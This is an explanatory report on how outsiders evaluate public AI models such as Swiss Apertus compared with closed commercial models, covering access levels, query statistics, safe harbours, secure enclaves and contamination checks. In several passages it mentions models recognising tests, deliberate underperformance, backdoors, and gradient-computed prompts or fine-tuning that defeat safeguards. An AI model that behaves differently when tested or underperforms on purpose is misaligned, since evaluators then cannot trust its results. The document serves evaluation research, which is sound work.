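# Independent evaluation of public AI models, and how private developers evaluate theirs

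## What is a public AI model, and what makes an evaluation independent?

Companies build most of the AI models that people use, and they decide what outsiders may see of them. Universities, state computing centres and other public bodies build a smaller number as shared infrastructure, like a library or a rail line. One example is Apertus, a Swiss language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece). Anyone can download Apertus, read its code, rebuild its training data and examine its internal workings. Outsiders can test a closed commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, only in the ways its owner permits.

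Supporters of public AI tend to conclude from this contrast that the builders of public models are more accountable than companies. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that argues for public investment in AI, describes the present industry as a few "publicly unaccountable" firms. Whether the freedom to inspect Apertus makes its builders more accountable than a company depends on what "public", "independent" and "accountable" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

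### Apertus

Three public institutions lead the work on Apertus: EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, and CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (also called weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). According to the technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the team trained the models on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of openly available text in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it non-English.

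EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus*, names the funders. CSCS provided more than 10 million hours of processor time on its Alps supercomputer for Apertus and some related research models. The ETH Board, which supervises the federal institutes, also paid, and Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, contributed as a partner.

Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. It accepts images and audio as well as text, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* also lists better reasoning, instruction following and use of software tools. The technical lead, Imanol Schlag, says there that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". It is a foundation for other people's products. By September 2026 it had passed four million downloads, and the project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus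 lived up to the hype?*

### Degrees of publicness

The Public AI Network defines public AI by three features. Public access means that everyone can use the essential tools free or at cost. Open code alone is not enough if language, money or geography still keeps people from using them. Public accountability means that the public has ultimate control, through mechanisms that make developers change direction when the public objects. The third feature, permanent public goods, means that somebody must fund the results for the long term and prevent private firms from later taking exclusive control of them.

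*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, treats publicness more as a matter of degree. It considers an AI project's attributes (whether it is open, accessible and compatible with other systems), its functions (whether it serves public goals such as sharing knowledge) and the control the public has over it. It applies these criteria to the "stack" of computing power, data and models from which developers make AI, and defines six levels, which it calls a gradient of publicness.

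| Level | What it covers | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components from companies, openly shared | PyTorch, a software library that Meta opened | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Company-run infrastructure with a public orientation | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3 | Public computing centres | The EU's AI Factories | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
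| 4 | Components made as public goods | Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of recorded speech | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5 | The full stack, on commercial computers | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | High | Moderate to high | Low, at least over computing |
| 6 | The full stack, all of it public | Alia, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

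The ordering is rough because levels 3 and 4 describe parts of models, while levels 5 and 6 describe whole models. Common Voice can therefore be under more public control than Alia despite sitting two levels below it. OLMo and Alia differ mainly in whose computers trained them. The Allen Institute publishes its model, code and data but trained OLMo on Google's machines. The Barcelona centre, a public research institution, trained Alia on its own supercomputer, MareNostrum 5.

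The white paper came out four months before Apertus, so the model's place on the scale has to be inferred. Public institutions trained Apertus on a public supercomputer, Alps, and published the result under a permissive licence, which puts it at level 6 alongside Alia. But Alps runs on Nvidia chips, as The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* notes, and Sieker and colleagues mention the near-monopoly in chip production as one reason why few projects, if any, are fully public. Access to Apertus also depends partly on private companies. CSCS runs a service for Swiss academics on its own machines, but business customers reach the model through Swisscom, and much of the wider public uses Public AI, a non-profit service whose partners include Amazon Web Services and Intel. The Swiss institutions therefore built Apertus as a level 6 model, though its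 deployment involves some level 5 dependence.

A high level on this scale shows little about accountability. Sieker and colleagues accept public oversight, public funding or public production as forms of control, and Apertus easily meets the last two. The Public AI Network's standard is harder to meet. A grant of supercomputer time does not give Swiss residents a way to make the Apertus team change course.

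### Ownership, openness and purpose

Some of the confusion about public AI comes from treating ownership, openness and purpose as a single property. Ownership is who builds and controls a model, openness is what others may see and reuse, and purpose is what the builders made it for. In practice, one doesn't determine the others. The Allen Institute is not a government body, but its OLMo model is as open as Apertus and serves a public aim. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have both released model weights that anyone can download, but neither is a public body.

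In this report, a public AI model has all three properties: its builders develop it for a stated public purpose, it is under public control or public accountability, and its main components are open to all. Definitions based on ownership alone are less useful for studying evaluation. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) reserves the term for government efforts and excludes open-source projects that no government backs. It includes the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, a US research programme to which OpenAI and Anthropic donate access to their models. This is reasonable for a study of industrial policy, but those models remain closed to the programme's researchers. A private developer is a company that builds AI models and decides for itself what outsiders may see of them.

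Openness has degrees of its own. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are examples. With the weights, a researcher can run the model, alter it and watch its internal activity, but may learn almost nothing about the text that went into it; Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that such releases often disclose little more than the number of training tokens. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training data or the means to rebuild them, its code and its documentation. For Apertus the release includes the training code, scripts that reconstruct the data, the tests the team ran, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at stages of its training. (Many people call such models "open source", but others use that phrase for open-weight models too, so "fully open" is safer.)

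### Models and deployed systems

According to EPFL's release announcement, using Apertus in practice requires servers and an interface as well as the model's weights. Most products also add components such as standing instructions to the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and search tools that fetch documents. The deployed system is the model together with all of these.

A case from Zurich shows why evaluators need the distinction. Liip, a digital agency, runs ZüriCityGPT, which answers residents' questions by retrieving relevant documents and then having a language model write the reply. When Liip tried Apertus in it, one answer about the city's population was wrong. Ibrahim reports that the error was only partly due to the model, because the retrieval software had not selected the most recent source. Someone who saw only the answer could not have told which component was at fault.

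Tests of a commercial chatbot measure the company's filters along with its model, whereas tests of downloaded Apertus weights measure the model alone. Results from the weights also reveal little about the 70 or more products that other organisations have built on Apertus. Those organisations do not have to be as open as the Swiss team, and the team itself advises further testing before anyone uses Apertus.

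### What an evaluation is

An AI evaluation is an empirical test of what a model or system can do, how safely it behaves or what risks it carries. For example, an evaluator might write 100 requests for help with phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords. The evaluator gives a model each request and counts a refusal as a pass. If the model refuses 90, the pass rate is 90 percent.

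If the requests are a fair sample of such requests, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, and using 1,000 requests would reduce it to about two. More requests would not reduce the other uncertainties. In some replies, the model may politely decline and then supply a usable template anyway. If 8 of the 90 refusals are like that, a strict marker will report 82 percent. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent, so the result means little without a second set of harmless requests that the model should answer. The evaluator also has to decide whether to test only in English or also in Romansh, and whether to test the model alone or a chatbot with a filter in front of it.

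All of these are judgement calls, and they can change the headline score by more than the statistical error, so it matters who makes them. In an internal evaluation, the developer does, as the Apertus team did for the results in its technical report. In a third-party evaluation, the tester is an organisation that neither built the model nor deploys it. Some third-party evaluations are commissioned: the developer asks for the work, usually pays for it, and agrees the terms with the tester. Testers carry out others without being asked. For example, Swissinfo's journalists tested Apertus with their own prompts and found gender and ethnic bias (Ibrahim, 2025, *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*). Liip is a borderline case because it did not help build Apertus but runs the product in which it tested the model.

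### Independence

"Third-party" describes who the evaluator is. Independence is about the terms on which the evaluator works, and a third party can easily lack it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study of who controls the means of testing, set out three conditions and treat all of them as necessary:

- **Free judgement.** Evaluators choose their methods, interpret their results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure.
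- **The ability to run tests and repeat them.** This takes access to the model, computing power and working tools.
- **Continuity.** The institution behind the evaluation lasts long enough to keep assessing models over time.

An evaluator can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A university group might be free to publish whatever it likes but rely on donated cloud credits that will run out. A well-equipped testing firm might have signed a contract that lets the developer remove findings from its report.

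Downloadable weights help a lot with the first two conditions. Evaluators who download Apertus need no approval from EPFL and no account that could be suspended. Their copy also stays the same, so they can repeat the phishing test a year later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or retire the model behind a commercial service. Hardware remains a constraint. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, which takes several specialised processors. The smaller model needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card. Evaluators who rent machines or use a hosted version of Apertus depend on that supplier instead of the developer. They also still need money for salaries until Apertus 2.0, which the team plans for 2027.

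### Accountability

A developer is accountable when it must explain itself to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. The Public AI Network's idea of accountability is closer to steering, in which the public directs the work while it is going on. Transparency is not enough for accountability, because it may supply the explanation but not someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

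For example, the Apertus team filtered its training data using robots.txt, a small file that website owners can use to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. The team applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to pages that crawlers had collected in earlier years. Because the team published its data scripts, a newspaper that had blocked AI crawlers by that date can in principle rebuild the data and look for its old articles.

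If the newspaper finds some, it has a far fuller explanation than most commercial developers would give it, but somebody still has to judge whether this is a serious breach or a tolerable error. Another newspaper, which blocked crawlers only in March 2025, would object to the cut-off date itself, and running the scripts cannot settle whether that date was fair. Someone must also have the power to act on these judgements, perhaps a court, a data protection authority or the ETH Board as funder and supervisor. The published scripts give these bodies better evidence but no new powers. Openness also makes a remedy harder in one respect, because the Apertus team cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it.

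## What access do outside researchers need?

Evaluators of closed models have mostly been limited to sending prompts and reading the replies. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that this is too little access for a serious audit. Much of the later debate starts from their paper. They also asked auditors to state what access they had, since finding no problems is weaker evidence when the auditor could only send prompts than when they could also examine the model's internals.

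### Four kinds of access

An evaluator with black-box access can choose a model's inputs and see its outputs. This is enough to measure how often the model refuses phishing requests, or whether it answers worse in Romansh than in German. But the evaluator can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted during training to make the model misbehave, because the trigger might be a single odd string of characters that a tester would type only by luck.

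Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, most often the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. This lets testers measure small risks with far fewer queries. Suppose someone asks a model whether a dangerous gas is safe to inhale, and the model puts 97 percent on "no" and 3 percent on "yes". Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a black-box tester would have to ask about 100 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one "yes". A grey-box tester can read off the 3 percent after asking once. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, note that testers can also use grey-box access to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data. But to find out how the model would stand up to the best attack that someone with a stolen copy could devise, a tester also needs gradients, which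 measure how the output would shift if each part of the input, or each weight, changed slightly.

White-box access gives evaluators a model's weights, gradients and internal activity. They can use the gradients to compute prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, often gibberish that no human tester would think to type. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on new examples, to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. It often does. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

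White-box access also helps researchers find the causes of a model's behavior. Swissinfo's journalists found gender bias in Apertus by prompting it, which shows that the bias exists but not where it arises. Tlaie and Farrell describe a method that changes selected activity inside a model and measures how the output changes, and researchers have used it to trace gender bias in smaller language models. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users' opinions. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which the model did not pander to conservatives or liberals, while a white-box tester can check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes the two groups. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that this kind of pandering will not occur. These methods are still imperfect, and nobody has a complete account of how a large model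 computes its answers. Even a complete account would not explain why the developers trained the model as they did or what they knew about its faults when they released it.

Auditors need outside-the-box access, meaning access to training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff, to find out whether the test questions were in the training data, whether the people who rated the model's answers came from one narrow group, or how the developer reacted to a bad internal result. Audits of widely used datasets have found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. Auditors still have to run the finished model to find out how it will answer a new prompt.

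*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that queries work whatever the model's internal design, create fewer risks than deeper access, and show how the system behaves in practice. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Casper and colleagues also want queries and ask for more access only where the stakes call for more scrutiny. The main dispute is over how much queries reveal about behaviour in practice, because they show only how one version of a system behaved on the prompts that somebody tried. Researchers can partly calculate how far the results extend beyond those prompts.

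### What queries alone can show

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 phishing requests and it refuses them all. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 refusals is (1 − *p*)^300, or about 4.9 percent when *p* is 1 percent. A higher failure rate would make 300 refusals even less likely, so the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. In general, *n* trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n* at the same confidence level, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 trials without a failure.

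If a service received 100,000 phishing requests a day, 1,000 would succeed at a 1 percent failure rate, and one would succeed at a rate of 1 in 100,000. But a person marking one reply a minute would need 5,000 hours to mark 300,000. Software can do the marking, but it also makes errors. If it misses half of all failures, the true bound is twice the calculated one. Companies also limit how many queries an account may send.

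The bound applies only to the kind of prompt the evaluator sampled. If all 300 were blunt requests in English, the result doesn't limit the failure rate for requests in Romansh, or for requests posing as a scene from a novel. Three hundred rewordings of one request are not 300 independent trials either. And attackers don't sample at random. Suppose one phrase in ten million makes the model comply. Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss it, and the failure rate on ordinary prompts will be tiny, but the first person to find the phrase can use it every time and post it online. As Casper and colleagues observe, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, and the bound assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones.

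A model that recognises tests breaks this assumption in a way the evaluator may not notice. If it identifies 270 of the 300 prompts as tests and refuses them for that reason, only the other 30 are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and 30 clean trials give a bound of about 10 percent instead of 1 percent. If it recognises all 300, they give no bound on its ordinary behaviour. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception in tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

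Carmakers have exploited the same weakness on purpose. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that an AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing and it controls the system under test.

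### Access Levels

Casper and colleagues focused mostly on what auditors can do with a model and what they can learn about its development. Charnock and colleagues, who write about tests for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks, add time as a third dimension, separate from model access and information. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to provide "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels to fill this gap, each including everything in the one before.

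| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model, earlier checkpoints and versions without refusal training; read the model's written reasoning; switch filters on and off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; standing instructions and tools; statements about internal tests; which safeguards exist and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
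| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune on their own data; change how the model picks tokens; see token probabilities and filter responses | Settings used when the model runs; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | See and change internal activity; use gradients; set their own training objective; inspect the filters directly | Breakdown of the datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

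Even AL1 gives researchers far more access than paying customers get, since customers cannot turn off the filters or try a version of the model that was not trained to refuse requests.

According to Charnock and colleagues, deeper access reduces false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous capability that the model has. If the model refuses a task, evaluators can test a version without refusal training, and the model's written reasoning can show whether it declined the task or failed at it. If the evaluators prompted the model badly, fine-tuning can bring out an ability that the prompts did not reach. If the model underperforms deliberately, evaluators might detect this with probes, small classifiers trained on its internal activity. Extra time and background information also help against false positives, because evaluators can rerun a surprising result before they report it. Most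 of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models with open weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model.

Giving evaluators more access also increases the risk of leaks and misuse. Even token probabilities have let researchers work out details of a model's size and architecture. With gradients and internal activity, an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Evaluators who fine-tune a model or probe its filters learn which tricks defeat the safeguards, so their notes would be valuable to a thief. A malicious evaluator given a version without refusals could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

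The usual answer is to let evaluators work through an interface on the developer's own servers, so that the weights never leave. Casper and colleagues call the fullest form of this "de facto white-box access", in which auditors may run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy it. Developers can add confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, logs of who did what, or supervised rooms on their premises. On-site work has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. All of this takes staff time, which is scarce just before a release. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think that AL2 is feasible for leading companies today. This is a judgement about risk, not a measurement, but it is plausible because companies have already offered most of the model access in AL2 to somebody at some point.

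That is also a weakness of the levels. AL2 is based on the best that companies have done so far, and no leading company appears to have given more information about training data than AL1 requires, so AL2 requires no more either. Papers also define the colour labels differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique, whereas Charnock and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box access and reserve white-box for evaluators who can set the training objective. An evaluator who reports "grey-box access" should therefore say what it included.

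### Records and people

An evaluator who wants to judge a company's conduct as well as its model needs more kinds of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outside experts with access to non-public information verify leading developers' claims about safety and security. Its table lists 37 possible sources of information in six groups.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
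|---|---|---|
| System access | 7 | Queries; the released version; a version with few safeguards; fine-tuning; weights |
| System information | 8 | Training documentation; test results; logs; records of computer use |
| Governance and process | 11 | Board minutes; incident reports; approval emails; interviews with staff and executives |
| Operations and context | 4 | Sitting in on meetings; following a procedure from start to finish |
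| External feedback | 2 | Users' complaints; letters from outside researchers |
| Public information | 5 | System cards (developers' reports on new models); regulatory filings; press coverage |

Only seven of the 37 involve handling the system itself. Researchers can show that a model complies with phishing requests by querying it, but they need emails, minutes or interviews to show that an employee warned about this and a manager released the model anyway. A fully open release provides most of the seven and some of the other 30, but it does not by itself provide minutes or interviews, whoever the developer is.

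Some entries on the list help auditors detect what a company is hiding. Records of computer use, for instance, could reveal a large training run that produced a model the auditors never saw. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without good reason. They do not expect every audit to use the whole list, and they concede that audits thorough enough to rule out serious deception are not yet feasible.

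### Time, versions and the deployed system

Tests for dangerous capabilities are most useful before release, while the developer can still delay the model or strengthen its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, compared with the 20 business days listed in the paper's table. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have and try the obvious attacks. They rarely have time to build a test for a new ability and redo it if technical faults spoil half the runs. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the evaluators may end up testing a version that is never released.

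Access before release is also an issue for public models. Outside researchers can study Apertus for as long as they like, but they can download it only once it is released, when its developers can no longer recall the copies. To test a new version before then, they need an invitation from the Swiss team, just as they would from a company.

Evaluators also need more than one version of a model. If a model refuses 300 phishing requests, evaluators cannot tell whether it could have written a convincing message. They can find out by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse. This also shows the worst case if the safeguards fail. Evaluators need the version that the public will use to test how well the safeguards work, so Brundage and colleagues also list that version. Evaluators with open weights can often make a helpful-only version themselves by fine-tuning the model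 to stop refusing. With a closed model, they have to ask the developer for one, and they must trust that the version they test is the one that customers get. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a more compliant one. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about its design.

Most people use a deployed system rather than a bare model. When a commercial chatbot blocks an answer, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a filter caught the request, the model declined it or the interface cut off the reply. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting trade-off. Researchers would like to test the products that millions of people use, but rigorous work needs the deep and stable access that mostly comes with open models. Downloading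 a model's weights does not resolve this, because someone with full access to Apertus still cannot see how ZüriCityGPT's retrieval software chose its sources unless Liip opens up that software as well.

### Permission to test

A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with phishing has to ask it to, which the company's usage policy probably forbids. Breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company may close the account or sue. Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects that depend on the same account.

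The paper's account of the consequences is based on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, not on a survey. It describes researchers who choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, test text when images would be more revealing, or share a finding only with friends. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but the companies choose the participants, and applicants without connections may never hear back.

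Longpre and colleagues ask companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The first is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows a published disclosure policy. The second protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Letting universities or non-profits decide who qualifies for this protection would stop companies from favouring friendly researchers. Failing that, companies could at least offer a transparent appeal. Computer security offers a partial model, since the US Department of Justice says in its guidance that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. Neither commitment would give researchers deeper access than ordinary customers have, and researchers would still be subject to criminal law, for example on abusive images.

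*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, covers what should happen after a researcher finds a flaw in an AI model. It proposes standard flaw reports and disclosure programmes that offer legal protection and cover more than conventional security bugs. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports to other affected companies, because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others, and a researcher who tells only the first company leaves the rest exposed.

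Companies have adopted these measures unevenly at best. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the protections that developers and policymakers should introduce. They wrote that auditors should qualify only if they follow established good practice, and that the protection should not leave nobody liable for harm.

### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators need information that developers keep secret, but they also have their own secrets to protect, especially their test questions. If the questions leak into a model's training data, later scores will partly measure memorization. A developer who knows the questions can also train for them, and questions about cyberattacks or weapons may be dangerous in themselves. Yet an evaluator who tests a closed model through the company's interface sends every question to the company's servers in readable form. Some companies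 promise not to keep the data, but evaluators cannot verify this.

Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P*_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*_M what the owner requires. Let *P*_E and *R*_E be the same for the evaluator. The problem arises when *P*_M ∩ *R*_E and *P*_E ∩ *R*_M are both non-empty. The model's weights may be in the first overlap, and the test questions may be in the second. The owner has no direct need to read the questions, but it may want assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed rules, and the simplest way to get that is to watch the test. At present the owner usually wins such conflicts, since most outside evaluations are voluntary and the owner can withdraw.

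One objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't easily check whether the evaluator did good work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators, with more openness where the subject is less sensitive. Another objection is that developers know their models best and could improve a test if they saw it. Anthropic made this point after an early audit by the group now called METR. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. Independence seems worth the extra time for a final test, but less so while evaluators are still developing their methods.

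If a developer and an outside researcher could agree on a neutral intermediary, it could hold both the model and the test in confidence. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But the versions that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed hide only the model, so the model's owner can still see the test.

Most practical work has gone into secure enclaves. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software running inside and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The developer checks the fingerprint before sending the model's weights, and the researchers check it before sending their test questions. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

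In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial as a rehearsal without real secrets, because the model, GPT-2, was already public and the test data were five rows of a public biology dataset. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture. The procedure took 28 minutes. The transfer and computation took just over one minute, and the rest was spent getting people to agree to what the enclave would run.

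In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) added a public record that ties each result to the fingerprint of the tested model. Users could then check that the model answering them is the one that passed, not a swapped version. The prototype was slow because it ran without graphics processors, and it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against 12 cents for the same model on an ordinary graphics processor. They also had to compress the model, a small version of Llama, to make it fit. The compressed model scored 51 percent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 59 percent for the uncompressed one. They expect suitable graphics processors to remove most of the extra cost.

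In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, supplied unused questions from a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied its own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

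*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report, acknowledges gaps in the protection. An enclave protects the questions only if the software inside does not send them out, and developers want to keep that software secret too. The intended solution is to let developers hide parts of the code if those parts use only approved functions that cannot transmit data. Rewriting Gemini's code this way was too much work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing this. Google's own service also checked the chip's signature. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner.

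The pilot ran on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many machines working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for later work. They describe how the test ran but don't report Gemini's scores. The evaluators could keep their questions secret, but their access to the model was still limited to its answers.

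## What can outsiders check when weights, data and code are all public?

Outsiders can test Apertus after its release without an enclave, a contract or an invitation. Its developers published the model and most of what they used to build it, so researchers can run checks that are impossible on a closed model, though the work is laborious. The table covers the first version of Apertus, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe it.

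| Part of the release | What outsiders can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Run, alter and probe the model | Which texts went into training |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Give the model the same test at successive stages of training | What happened between two checkpoints |
| Data scripts and source lists | Rebuild the training text, search it and test the filters | Whether the team ran exactly these scripts |
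| Training code and logs | Read the settings and the training objective; repeat part of the run | Why the team preferred these settings |
| Evaluation code | Rerun the developers' tests, or change the prompts and the marking | Whether the tests reflect real use |
| Planted passages | Measure memorisation after a known number of exposures | Memorisation of texts that nobody has counted |

Of the three, public data add the most to what outsiders can check. *Test of Time* (2025) points out that nobody can prove from the weights alone that a given document was in the training set. It therefore used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and chose 40 scientific papers known to be in that data. It then applied a method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. The right paper was always among the top three of 10,000 documents for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 25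 percent of the time for questions that a language model had written about the same papers. Even with the data, then, it is hard to trace an answer to its source unless the question stays close to the original wording.

### Test questions in the training data

Researchers call it contamination when test questions have leaked into a model's training data. The usual check has four steps:

1. Break each test question into overlapping runs of words, often 13 words long.
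2. Search the training data for every run.
3. Flag each question that shares a run with the data.
4. Score the model again without the flagged questions.

In an invented example, a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, so it scores 70 percent. The search flags 200 of the questions, and the model answers 180 of those correctly (90 percent). It answers 520 of the other 800 correctly, so its score without the flagged questions is 65 percent.

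That may be too harsh, because the flagged questions could be easier. Suppose a second model, whose training data contain none of the 200 flagged questions, also scores 10 points higher on them than on the rest. The first model would then probably have answered about 75 percent of them correctly, or 150, without having seen them. Adding its 520 correct answers on the other 800 questions gives 670 out of 1,000, so the fairest estimate is 67 percent.

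*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, searched OLMo's training data for questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. It estimated that 24 percent of the questions appeared word for word in the data for OLMo 2, up from 1 percent for the first OLMo. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on those questions than on the rest. Even if memorisation explains that whole gap, it adds only about 1.5 points to the overall score (0.24 × 6.2).

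OLMo 2 scored 11.0 points higher on the humanities questions found in its training data than on the rest, but having seen those questions in training may not explain the whole gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also did better on the same questions, by 14.2 points. Llama may have trained on the same web pages, or the questions may be easier. Searching Llama's training data for the questions would help to decide, but outsiders cannot do this because Meta has not published the data.

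Contamination is usually accidental. According to *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for exact searches of web-scale text, blogs and papers quote test questions as examples, quiz sites copy them, and some test makers took their questions from the web. Developers remove some of these questions, but not from all their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes concentrating on data from the later part of training, because models seem to memorise most near the end. The Apertus team describes removing matches from its fine-tuning data. Anyone who relies on an old test should therefore search the earlier training text as well.

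Exact searches also miss translations and paraphrases. The Apertus team used a looser rule, which flagged a training example if the matching stretches covered more than half of a test question. This caught hundreds of translated problems, among them a fraction to simplify that appeared in English in the training data and in Urdu in the test. Removing the matches from one fine-tuning dataset hardly changed the results: the mean of the 13 published scores went from 0.470 to 0.466. (The report's text gives the averages as 0.442 and 0.443, but those are the figures in the table's column for a single test of social bias. Readers can catch such slips only when developers publish the full results.)

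Researchers can look for paraphrases of test questions in training data by converting texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) did this for Olmo 3, covering all of three fine-tuning datasets but only 1 percent of the much larger pretraining data. If a test question has a single paraphrase in the pretraining data, a 1 percent sample will miss it 99 times in 100.

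Developers' own contamination figures need careful reading too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes another open model family, reports that at most 0.026 percent of the documents in any of the family's training datasets matched a test. That is a share of training documents, not of test questions, and in a dataset of 10 million documents it would come to 2,600, which could be enough to cover a whole test. The developers scanned for 208 tests but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results, so anyone using one of the other 190 has to repeat the search.

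### Verbatim memorisation

Language models can sometimes reproduce training text word for word, which worries authors and anyone whose private details are in the data. Outsiders can test any model for this by giving it the opening of a known text and seeing whether it continues correctly. With a closed model, they don't know whether the text appeared in training or how often.

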